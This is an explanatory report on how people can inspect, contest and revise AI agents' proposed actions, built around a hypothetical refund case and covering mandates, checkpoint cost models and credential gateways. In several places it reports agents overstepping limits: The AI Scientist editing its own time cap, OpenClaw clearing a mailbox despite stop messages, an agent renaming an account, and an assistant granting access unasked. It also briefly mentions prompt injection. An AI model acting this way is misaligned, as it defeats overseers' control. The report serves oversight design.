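# How people can inspect, challenge and revise what an AI agent proposes before it acts

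## How an agent turns a request into actions

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. A chatbot replies to a question with text and the reader decides what to do about it, whereas an agent connected to a company's mailbox, files and payment account can send messages, change files and move money itself. Most agents today run on a large language model, the same kind of program that powers chatbots.

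People instruct agents in ordinary language and leave much unsaid, so an agent has to interpret a request before it can act on it. If it misinterprets the request, it can carry out every later step correctly and still do the wrong thing. The usual remedy is human oversight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define this as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They argue that checking finished outputs is not enough, because it misses some of the agents' errors and some actions are hard or impossible to reverse. Oversight therefore depends largely on what a person can see, dispute and change before the agent acts.

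### From words to effects

A language model by itself produces only text. To make an agent, developers add software that gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model can output a tool call, which is a structured request that makes another system read, write, send or compute something. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another tool call or a closing message to the user. This cycle may run twice or several hundred times. The record of its steps, tool calls and results is called the trace.

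*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts an agent's tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, such as a record in a customer database. Reasoning tools analyse data. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by making a bank transfer. A mistaken lookup usually does little harm until an action relies on it.

In a hypothetical case, an employee of a wholesaler tells the company's agent to "refund the customers who were charged twice". The agent can query the orders database, which is an internal operation because the wholesaler runs the database itself. It can also issue refunds through a payment provider. The provider's service is an authenticated outside tool, meaning that another organisation runs it and the agent needs a credential to use it. Here the credential is a secret key that the provider issued to the wholesaler.

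The employee's seven words are the request. The agent then proposes an interpretation, which covers what the words mean, which objects they concern and what the agent is assuming. Two readings are plausible. Under reading A, a customer was "charged twice" if two charges for one order have settled, meaning the money moved both times. This reading selects 412 refunds. Under reading B, the phrase covers any two equal charges to one customer on one day, which selects 460. The extra 48 are legitimate repeat orders. At 35 dollars each, refunding them would cost the wholesaler 1,680 dollars that it doesn't owe.

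Under both readings, the agent plans to find the matching charges, list them, send one refund per entry and report the total. The tool calls are also nearly the same. One line of the database query changes, and the agent then sends 412 refund calls under reading A or 460 under reading B, each with a charge number and an amount. These calls take money out of the wholesaler's account. If the agent took reading B, its closing message would accurately report 460 refunds and no failures.

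### What the user hands over

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call the space between what a user asks for and what an agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent has to turn the goal into a plan and then carry out the plan, and it can fail at either step. Their diagram places the model's interpretation between goal and plan, which is where the invented refund goes wrong.

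The later step can go wrong even when the earlier one went well. Passi and Singh describe a computational biology laboratory whose researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper procedure averages the speeds of each fly and then averages across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the researchers' tolerance and passed as correct. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the problem only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

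Delegating to an agent means giving it a limited part of one's authority. Passi and Singh's central point is that users delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent also judges which procedure to follow. The wholesaler's employee knows she has delegated sending refunds, but she may not notice that she has also let the agent decide what counts as a double charge. In an ordinary refund program, a programmer would have written that rule once, and anyone with access to the code could look it up, whereas an agent may decide it anew for each request.

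Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much discretion people hand over. It analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Each instruction set off around ten actions. The shares are approximate, because Anthropic was studying its own product and used a model to sort the decisions. A decision that looks like a detail of execution can also determine what a request means. In the refund case, the agent would choose between the two readings when it wrote the filter for a database query.

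### Four things that can be wrong

An agent can misread a request, assume something false, choose the wrong action, or propose an action it has no authority to take. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often each error occurs. It examines 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. The paper's categories fit these four errors only loosely, and one episode can carry several labels. The data also leave out misreadings that no developer noticed.

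Taking reading B is an error of meaning. The query runs properly, all 460 refunds go through, and 48 customers get money back for goods they ordered and kept. Of the episodes Tang and colleagues collected, 26.95% involved misread intent, and the misreadings tended to be plausible. In one, a developer asked for pagination, meaning explicit page navigation, but the agent built a page with infinite scrolling. In 44% of these episodes, the developer had left an important gap in the instruction.

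Suppose instead that the agent takes reading A but assumes that nobody has dealt with the complaints yet, when a clerk already repaid some of these customers by bank transfer on Tuesday. The agent has understood what the employee meant, but it still refunds those customers a second time. Asking the agent to restate the request would not expose the problem. The closest category in the coding data is a wrong diagnosis of the project or the state of the system, which accounts for 11.56% of episodes.

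The agent can understand the request and have the right facts but still choose the wrong action. It might refund both charges on each of the 412 orders instead of only the duplicate, giving the orders away free. The most similar problem Tang and colleagues report is faulty implementation, meaning code with errors of logic or syntax, which they found in 17.82% of episodes.

An agent may be able to take an action without having the authority to take it. The wholesaler might let support staff ask for a list of suspect charges but let only its finance department send refunds. The payment provider would still accept the agent's refund calls, because the credential permits refunds and doesn't include the wholesaler's internal rules. Passi and Singh describe a real case of an agent overstepping its limits. Sakana AI built a system called The AI Scientist to automate research, and its testers capped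 how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have looked for a way to shorten the run.

In the coding sessions, agents violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of episodes and went beyond the stated scope in 10.20%. The larger figure overstates how often agents exceeded their authority, because many of the violated constraints concerned working style, such as an instruction to reuse an existing to-do list.

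Different people can answer these questions. The employee knows which reading she meant, the clerk knows about Tuesday's transfers, and only the finance department can authorise the refunds. The person who clicks "approve" may be able to answer only one of the four questions.

### Inspecting, contesting and revising

Inspecting a proposal means seeing the agent's interpretation, its plan and its next action, with enough of the underlying data to judge them. Contesting it means disputing an interpretation or action with a reason that the system must answer or act on. Revising it means changing the interpretation, plan or action so that later steps follow the change.

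People need to inspect a proposal before they can contest it. If the employee sees only a box asking whether to issue 460 refunds, she can refuse, but she has no reason to prefer 412 and nothing specific to object to. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. If the box also shows the selection rule and a few of the doubtful entries, each a pair of charges with two different order numbers, she can reply that these customers ordered twice.

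To revise its proposal, the agent needs to know why the person objected. If the person only refuses, the agent has to guess what is wrong and may propose the same list again. If the person explains that these are separate orders, the agent can correct the rule that selected them, which changes the list, the total and the refund calls together. Deleting a few entries by hand would leave the rest of the 48 in place.

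The agent also has to act on the correction, not just acknowledge it and keep working from the old list. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One reported that redirecting a coding agent in the middle of a task did not bring it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start over.

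It is hard to establish how often agents correct themselves without an objection. Tang and colleagues found that 91.49% of the visible resolutions in their sessions needed explicit correction from the user. But they had selected episodes in which a developer pushed back, which raises that percentage, and only 9.33% of episodes showed a resolution.

### Before, during and after execution

Passi and Singh divide oversight by when it happens. Steering happens before execution and includes setting limits, supplying context and reviewing the plan. During real-time monitoring, a person watches the agent's actions as it works or evaluates them at a checkpoint, where work stops until a person or an automated check has evaluated it. Post-hoc auditing happens afterwards and uses the outputs and the trace to reconstruct what the agent did.

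In the hypothetical wholesaler example, the mistake is harder to correct the later someone finds it. Before any refund goes out, the employee can settle all 48 repeat orders with one answer. Someone who notices the mistake as the first refunds go out can still stop the rest. An auditor who finds it on Friday has to ask 48 customers to pay again.

The stages can overlap. The agent has to query the database to learn that the two readings of the request differ by 48 refunds, so the best time to question the employee may be mid-run, after the query and before the first payment.

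Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers did two kinds of work before execution: they configured the agent in advance and drafted a plan with it. Participants discussed review after execution the most, and they rarely monitored agents in real time. The researchers hypothesize that participants had divided their tasks into pieces small enough to check at the end. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere or today. Relying on review after execution would in any case work badly for refunds, because a refund starts to cost money once the provider processes it, whereas a developer can often discard bad code before anyone runs it.

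### Longer runs and wider reach

Review is becoming more pressing in 2026 because agents work for longer with less step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. Only about one turn in a thousand ran that long, while the median turn lasted around 45 seconds. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right for programmers watching a screen, but it is less reassuring where nobody is watching or where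 the mistake looks like ordinary progress, as the 48 extra refunds would.

Agents are also acting in more of the systems that people depend on. Stein tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated that action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate is based on downloads, so it doesn't measure how often agents called the tools. Most action tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein found that the use of higher-stakes tools for financial transactions was growing fast.

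## Deciding what the agent may do alone and what must wait for a person

An agent that works for long stretches without step-by-step approval needs a mandate before it starts. This is a written statement of what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it must never do. Whoever writes it divides up the authority of a principal, meaning the person, organisation or program whose authority an action draws on. In the hypothetical refund case, the principal is the wholesaler. The employee who typed the request can pass on only the part of the wholesaler's authority that she holds.

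Companies write down much less when they delegate to people than when they delegate to software agents. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an employee who can do something and is formally allowed to may still hold back because it looks wrong in the circumstances. Professional duty, supervision and the risk of losing a job encourage that restraint. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, adds that colleagues say "I don't know" and that an organisation can question or discipline them afterwards. Software agents lack these safeguards, so the principal has to spell out much of what an employee would already know.

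### Writing the mandate

A mandate should state the agent's purpose, what the agent may do alone and within what limits, which actions need approval, which are forbidden, who may object, and when the mandate expires. The wholesaler in the invented case might write the following mandate for its refund agent.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Return money to customers whom we charged twice. |
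| Permitted alone | Read orders and charges. Draft a list of refunds. |
| Limits | At most 500 refunds and 20,000 dollars per batch. Each refund goes to the card we charged and never exceeds the charge. |
| Needs approval | Every batch. A finance manager approves the selection rule, the number of refunds and the total before the first payment. |
| Forbidden | Editing orders, payment details or this mandate. |
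| Who may object | The employee who made the request, or the head of customer service. Either can stop a batch by giving a reason, and it stays stopped until finance has answered. |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m., or immediately if we change the model, its tools or the refund policy. |

People can judge the agent's reading of an instruction against its stated purpose. Dykstra describes a security agent told to "reduce alert volume", which might comply by suppressing noisy alerts that the security team needs. If the instruction had included the aim of helping analysts find real attacks sooner, anyone could see that the agent had failed. But a mandate can settle only the ambiguities that its author foresees. The wholesaler's purpose clause is weaker because it repeats "charged twice" without defining it, so both readings seem to satisfy it.

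The limits don't reveal the misreading either, because reading A produces a batch worth 14,420 dollars and reading B one worth 16,100, both under the cap. A cap limits how much a mistake can cost but doesn't identify which refunds are mistakes. The approval clause offers more protection, because the finance manager has to look at the rule that selected the customers as well as the total.

No one can list every harmful action in advance, so Shajari's design blocks any consequential action that the agent's permissions don't cover. The wholesaler could adopt the same default and require the agent to ask before doing anything that isn't in the table. The short forbidden list would then cover actions that even an approver can't allow on the spot.

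The mandate should include a right to object because the person who can spot the mistake, here the employee, may not be the approver. Public descriptions of agents rarely explain how anyone could object. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, manuals, governance documents and similar sources. Of these, 40 clearly explained how agents reach their tools, 6 clearly explained where checkpoints fall, and 1 clearly explained how someone could challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources for their technical detail. The counts show what outsiders can learn, and companies may have controls that they don't publish.

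An expiry date prevents a permission from lasting longer than the reasons for it, but a date alone may not be enough. Shajari cites a case from OWASP, a software-security organisation, in which a procurement agent is authorised to make a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase on the old authorisation. The wholesaler's mandate therefore also ends when certain things change. These clauses restrain the agent only if software outside its control enforces them, which the next section covers.

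### Being right and being allowed

If the agent settles on reading A, picks the right 412 refunds and reports that it is 99% sure, it still has no right to send the money, because the mandate reserves that decision for finance. If the finance manager approves the list of 460 instead, the agent has permission to make 48 mistaken payments. A proposal therefore needs one check on whether it fits the facts and what the employee meant, and a separate check on who has the power to decide.

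Shajari similarly distinguishes capability from justified authority. An agent may be able to perform an action and have legitimate access to the system involved, even when the evidence about its reliability or the current conditions no longer justify letting it act. Measures of the agent's uncertainty can inform that judgment, but Shajari argues that they should not count as authorisation.

Dykstra notes that current AI systems write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for what they say, and that their stated confidence is only weakly related to their reliability. If agents gained authority to act alone by sounding sure, a badly calibrated agent would gain the most.

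People who delegate work to an AI system can use a policy that ignores how confident the system says it is. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a mathematical policy for deciding how much authority to give an AI system. In one simulation, the policy's designers changed the system's reported confidence but kept the underlying evidence and recommendations the same. The amount of authority delegated hardly changed. The policy doesn't treat self-reported confidence as evidence, so this result confirms that it works as intended. It doesn't show that managers would be just as little influenced by a confident recommendation.

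### Authority that narrows with the evidence

A fixed mandate stays in force until it expires, even if the reasons for trusting the agent no longer hold. Shajari proposes adjusting the agent's authority whenever those reasons change. The principal first sets the most authority the agent can ever have. Within that limit, each permission depends on particular evidence, such as a test result. If that evidence stops applying, the permission shrinks or disappears, and new evidence can restore it.

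Test results can stop applying when an agent's work changes. Suppose the wholesaler tested its agent on last year's refund requests, when customers bought only single items. The wholesaler then starts selling subscriptions, which routinely produce equal charges to the same customer. The old results are still accurate, but they are weak evidence of how the agent handles subscriptions. Under Shajari's scheme, the wholesaler might let the agent draft refund lists but not send refunds until it passes new tests.

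A new model, prompt, tool or stored memory can change an agent's behaviour while its name and credentials stay the same. Shajari argues that when such a change is relevant to authorisation, the agent shouldn't keep its earlier authority just because it is nominally the same agent.

Shajari tested the idea in software with a simulated stockbroker, whose authority shrank and recovered as the rules required. The tests cover only trading and don't show that the scheme prevents harm. The scheme also depends on someone recording which evidence supports which permission, and on the system detecting relevant changes. It would not catch the refund misreading by itself, because nothing about the agent or the evidence changed on Wednesday when the employee typed an ambiguous sentence. Narrowing authority can keep an agent from doing work that nobody has tested it on, but someone still has to check how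 it interprets each request.

### How a misreading spreads

When an agent misreads a request, the mistake can spread through several kinds of record. The first is the agent's working context, the text that the model receives at each step. If the refund agent writes "460 customers were charged twice" into that text, later steps may treat it as fact, and the plan has no step for rechecking what counts as a double charge.

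The agent may also save its selection rule in notes that it keeps between sessions. It would then start from reading B for next month's refunds, even if the new request were clearer. If it hands the list to a second agent that writes apology emails, that agent might receive 460 names without the order numbers that would reveal the mistake. Once the refunds and emails have been sent, correcting the notes won't undo them.

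*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for Alex to answer, falsely believing it had asked Alex. The task had not authorized the agent to rename accounts, so a mandate that blocked unlisted actions would have ruled that out.

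Wang and colleagues studied 95 other failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. The original error stayed within one kind of record or resource in only 10 runs, reached two kinds in 42, and reached three or more in 43. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it. In 10 runs, the agent managing the group garbled the task or replaced it with a different one at the start, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question.

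The evidence about carry-over between sessions is less direct. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns between developers and coding agents persisted across neighbouring sessions on the same project. Stored notes could cause this, but so could a difficult project or a developer who keeps giving vague instructions.

### Tracing failures to early steps

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of the field, observes that an agent can instead fail silently, and the consequences of a bad early decision can appear many steps later. To find the cause, researchers therefore have to read the trace from the beginning.

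*Aegis* (2025) analyses 142 failed runs across five kinds of work and three models, with 3,656 turns between an agent and its environment. It labels each failure at the first subtask that went wrong, because an early mistake, such as retrieving the wrong data, can make everything after it incorrect. This helps separate causes from consequences, but the labels can't be used to prove that the first failure is the important one, because the method assumes it.

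Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured the timing more directly. They collected runs of coding agents on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal, using seven models with three sets of agent software. Their final sample contained 1,794 runs averaging roughly 35 steps, and 1,184 of the runs failed. A model drafted labels for each run, then two people read the whole trace and decided the final labels.

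For every failed run, the annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which they saw no recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no recovery at about step 12, and the median first visible sign at about step 16. A person who waits for a visible sign will therefore often step in too late. The annotators knew how each run ended, so they could identify decisive errors more easily than someone watching live. The models also date from 2025, and newer agents may make fewer such errors or recover from more of them.

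Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 95 runs. In the larger of their two collections, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared after another 67%. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. The refund agent would make the same mistake if its query returned two different order numbers for each of the 48 pairs and it ignored them.

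In 34 runs the agent responded after noticing trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but it never fully removed the error. The new plans tended to change the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the problem. Wang and colleagues also estimated which controls could have addressed each error. Setting the task and its limits at the start, much as a mandate does, could have addressed 67% of the failures, compared with 33% for human review. An independent judge reading the evidence the agent had neglected had the highest estimate, at 74%.

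Those percentages are judgments about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A language model made these judgments and all the other annotations, and the researchers had not yet measured how closely it agreed with human annotators. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about errors that lead to payments or messages. All three studies of failed runs support checking early, but they don't show how often an agent makes an early error and then corrects it.

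### The compounding sum

People often explain the risk of long tasks by pointing out that small chances of error add up across steps. If each step has a 98% chance of success and errors are independent, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one run in three contains at least one mistake.

Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. That is plausible for unrelated accidents, such as a mistyped amount in one refund and a lost connection in the next, but not when several steps rely on the same interpretation. If the refund agent has chosen reading B, all 48 extra refunds follow from that one decision.

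An agent's average accuracy per step doesn't show how often it completes a whole run without a mistake. Two hypothetical agents each carry out 20 steps per run and get 98% of them right on average, which is 0.4 wrong steps per run. The first makes independent errors, so it completes about 67% of its runs without a mistake. The second misreads the request in 2% of its runs and gets all 20 steps wrong in those runs, but makes no other errors, so it completes 98% of its runs without a mistake.

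The two agents need different kinds of review. Checking one step of the first agent's work catches only the error at that step, while one good check of the second agent's interpretation prevents every error it makes. Real agents make both kinds of mistake, so a per-step success rate is a poor guide to where a person should look. The rate can also hide a mistaken interpretation. If the wholesaler counted a refund as successful whenever the payment provider accepted it, reading B would score 460 out of 460.

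### When a checkpoint is worth its cost

Whether a checkpoint pays depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent has made an error, q the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss if the error goes through, and u the share of that loss that nobody can recover. Without a review, the expected permanent loss is p × L × u. The review removes a fraction q of it, so it pays when

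p × q × L × u > the cost of the review.

Suppose the wholesaler thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread the request, and that a finance manager who sees the selection rule would notice the mistake 60% of the time. A misreading would lose the company 1,680 dollars, half of which it could recover from customers. The expected saving from a review is 0.2 × 0.6 × 1,680 × 0.5, or about 101 dollars. If the manager's time costs a dollar a minute, a ten-minute review costs 10 dollars and leaves the wholesaler about 91 dollars better off on average.

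Approving the 460 refunds one at a time does worse, though it looks more careful. At 30 seconds each, the work takes 3 hours and 50 minutes and costs 230 dollars. Even a reviewer who caught every mistaken refund would save only 0.2 × 1 × 1,680 × 0.5, or 168 dollars. A real reviewer would probably save less, because each mistaken refund looks ordinary on its own, with a real customer, two equal charges and an amount of 35 dollars. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that constant approvals can cause fatigue and superficial consent, which would lower q as the list went on. A later section covers how often reviewers catch errors.

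A second review is worth less than the first. If the first reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a misreading, the chance that one remains undetected falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would save about 40 dollars if the two reviewers' oversights were independent. But two people who see the same misleading summary are likely to miss the same thing, and then the second review saves very little.

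The formula also shows why the review belongs after the query and before the first refund, because q is low until the manager can see how many customers each reading selects, and the loss begins with the first payment. Shi and DiFranzo similarly put checkpoints before changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where an action affects people other than the user. They note that a checkpoint after a payment "records consent too late".

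*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller model of when to check an agent's work, for tasks where a mistake only wastes time. The model compares the time a check takes with the time a user would otherwise lose finding an error and waiting while the agent redoes the work. It assumes that once one step is wrong, every later step is wrong too. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time.

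They tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks along the way cut average completion time by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and only about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. A misread request is an early error almost by definition, so the result supports checking the agent's interpretation. The size of the benefit may not carry over to real use, because six of each participant's seven runs contained a planted error, whereas the accuracy figures in the model imply errors in about two runs out of three.

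### Limits of the calculation

The wholesaler's 20% figure for p is a guess, so it helps to work out how wrong it could be before the answer changes. With the other figures fixed, the ten-minute review is worthwhile as long as p exceeds about 2%, or one misreading in 50 such requests, so the wholesaler doesn't need a precise estimate to justify it. Approving each refund individually would be worthwhile only if p exceeded about 27%, even with a perfect reviewer.

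Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with published accuracy figures and updating them as the agent succeeds or fails in actual use. That should be better than relying on intuition, since many of their participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although agents frequently failed at it. A good record can still mislead if the work changes, as it did when the wholesaler introduced subscriptions. Dykstra also points out that outsiders can steer an agent's interpretation by planting instructions in the documents it reads, so its failure rate on ordinary requests may be a poor guide to its failure rate under attack.

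Weighing the price of a review against its expected savings is harder for rare disasters than for routine mistakes. Suppose an agent could permanently destroy records worth 10 million dollars, and a 500-dollar review would catch the error 60% of the time. If the chance of the error is 1 in 10,000, the review saves an expected 600 dollars, more than it costs. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, it saves only 300 dollars, less than it costs. A few hundred trial runs can't distinguish those two probabilities. It would be unwise to drop the review over such a small difference when one mistake could ruin the company.

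It also matters whose losses are counted. The wholesaler's 1,680 dollars covers only money that leaves its own account, not the trouble caused to a customer who spends an unexpected refund and is then told to return it. Harm to outsiders can be much larger in other cases. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that might cancel another passenger's travel. The company could add such harms to L, but it would still be weighing its own review costs against losses to people who never agreed to the risk. That is a reason to set a lower threshold for review when third parties are exposed, and to give them a way to object.

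When harm is recoverable, the calculation can justify letting the agent act alone. Tang and colleagues classified 90.5% of the breakdowns in their coding sessions as wasting developers' effort or reducing their trust, without irreversible damage to a system. In such work, u is often low, and checking every step would waste time. The figure is approximate because the model that classified the breakdowns agreed with human experts on severity only 64% of the time. The sessions also included destructive commands that nobody had authorised, so a low average doesn't make every action safe.

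Some decisions should stay with people whatever the calculation shows. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be. If the wholesaler's agent handled a thousand batches without a mistake, p would look close to zero and the calculation would no longer support a review. Finance might still insist on approving each batch because it answers for the company's money, and a good record doesn't transfer that responsibility to the agent. Whoever writes a mandate should therefore first set aside the decisions that belong to people, then use the calculation to place checkpoints among the rest.

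## Enforcing those limits in internal systems and authenticated outside tools

The easiest way to set an agent's limits is to write them in its instructions. The model usually follows them, but a limit that exists only as text fails if the model no longer has that text or doesn't follow it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her email inbox, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software replaces older text with a shorter summary to make room. By Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the compaction lost her instruction. The agent kept working to clear out old email while she sent it messages for about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW".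 She had to shut it down from the computer it ran on.

Reports differ on whether the agent deleted the emails. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, says it deleted over 200, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to. The explanation comes from Yue herself, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She said she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one. Whatever the cause, a credential that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have protected the inbox. Cancelling that credential might also have stopped the agent without a trip to the computer.

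An agent can also overstep a limit because it is trying to help. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing a workplace assistant that could file requests for access to data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form and, within seconds, tried to grant the access itself without being told to. This is one practitioner's account and doesn't include figures on how often this happens.

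Vuppala recommends giving the agent a connection that can only check who has access, and keeping the credential for changing access in a separate service. If the agent tries to change access, the application rejects the request, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it.

Developers train models to prioritise their operator's rules over other text. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) accept that this training makes models propose unauthorised actions less often, but argue it can't be the only barrier. Even a small failure rate is dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. If a hidden instruction works 2% of the time, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

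### The chain of principals

A limit outside the model has to apply to someone's authority, so the software must identify whose authority a call draws on. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on this question and described a chain of five parties. The user makes the request. The operator is the organisation that sets up the agent and supplies its tools and credentials. The main agent plans the work and may hand parts of it to sub-agents, and the tool carries out the operation.

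In the invented refund case, the chain runs from the employee to the wholesaler, then to the refund agent, any sub-agent it uses, and the payment provider's refund service. Each party can limit the ones after it. The operator can also forbid something the user asks for, and the user may not have the right to use every tool the operator has connected.

The tool at the end of the chain also sends text back to the agent. An email service, for example, delivers messages from strangers, and the agent reads them in the same working context as the employee's instructions. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep the record of who passed authority to whom separate from the record of where each piece of information came from.

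Companies often can't trace an agent's actions to a responsible person. Surapani and colleagues, who treat such industry figures as indicative, cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could do so in all their systems. The payment provider in the refund case would have the same problem, because it receives the wholesaler's valid key but no information about the employee.

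### One tool call, step by step

Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by seven items. For one refund, they might look like this:

| Item | In the invented refund |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Employee, wholesaler, refund agent, payment provider |
| Operation | Refund a charge |
| Target | The provider's refund service |
| Arguments | The charge number and 35 dollars |
| Delegated limits | At most 100 dollars per refund and 20,000 dollars a day |
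| Time and state | Wednesday, after finance approved the batch, with 210 refunds already sent |
| Evidence | The employee's request, the database query and its results, and finance's approval |

Before the model's call reaches the provider, other software intercepts it at what security engineers call a policy enforcement point. That software first authenticates the caller by establishing which person or program sent the call. It then compares the operation, target and arguments with the delegated limits and the current state to decide whether to authorise the call. If the mandate requires a person's approval, the software can hold the call until it has a record of that approval. It then passes on or blocks the call and logs the decision.

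Authentication alone doesn't establish that a call is allowed. Vuppala's test agent was working for a user who had signed in properly but had no authority to grant herself access. The software has to check every call when the agent makes it, because the agent chooses many of its actions after the task starts.

Software can easily check most of the items by reading an amount, adding up the day's refunds or looking up an approval. The evidence is harder to check. The software can record that a charge number came from a particular database query, but it needs a rule defining "charged twice" before it can check whether the query was the right one.

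### Inside the company and outside it

The wholesaler controls both ends of the connection between its own orders database and the agent. It can give the agent a database account that can read orders and charges but not edit them, so the database will reject any edit the agent attempts, regardless of the agent's instructions. The wholesaler can also require the employee's identity with each query, limit which records the agent can read, and keep its own log.

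The wholesaler has less control over the payment provider. The provider decides which scopes a credential can have, and a scope typically describes a kind of operation, such as refunding charges, but not the task that justifies it. In the invented case, the provider's scope allows any refund and can't include the wholesaler's daily cap, approval rule or Friday expiry. As Surapani and colleagues note, an outside service often has no information except who holds the credential.

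The wholesaler therefore needs its own gateway between the agent and the provider. The gateway is a program that checks the agent's refund calls and forwards the permitted ones. It keeps the provider's secret key and gives the agent a credential that works only at the gateway. If the agent could find the provider's key in a file, it could send refunds without going through the gateway. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a research system called MiniScope that similarly keeps reusable credentials with an intermediary. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the gateway's rules.

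The location of the wholesaler's checks affects what they can catch. A check in the software next to the model can use the whole conversation, but a sub-agent can bypass it by calling the provider through another route. A check at the provider covers every refund on the account but has no access to the conversation. A check at the gateway has the refund's arguments and can look up the order, but its information about the employee's request is limited to what the agent's software passes along. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining checks at several of these points because no single one has both the full context and complete control.

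Surapani and colleagues estimate that a detailed check against a task's limits may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, checking 460 refunds would add 46 seconds, which hardly matters given the money involved. The delay would matter more for an agent that makes hundreds of trivial lookups an hour, so the researchers suggest a quick check for calls known to be low-risk and a full one for the rest. Attackers might then try to disguise risky calls as routine ones.

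### What the standards record and leave open

Many outside services use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives an access token, a credential that usually carries one or more scopes and an expiry time. Two extensions to OAuth and a newer protocol for agents can make these permissions more precise.

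The first extension addresses who is acting. If the refund agent used the employee's own token, the receiving system could not tell them apart. *RFC 8693* defines token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. The new token can represent impersonation, where the agent is indistinguishable from the employee, or delegation, where the token identifies both the employee and the agent acting for her. Delegation is better for oversight because an auditor can see that the agent made the call.

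In token exchange, the authorization server, which issues the tokens, decides whether to name both parties. Each service defines what its scopes mean, and the standard sets no requirements for how the parties establish trust. McGuinness (2026) says in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal, that existing specifications also lack a consistent way to represent who acts for whom across different types of token. Two companies could both support token exchange and still fail to understand each other's record of the agent's role.

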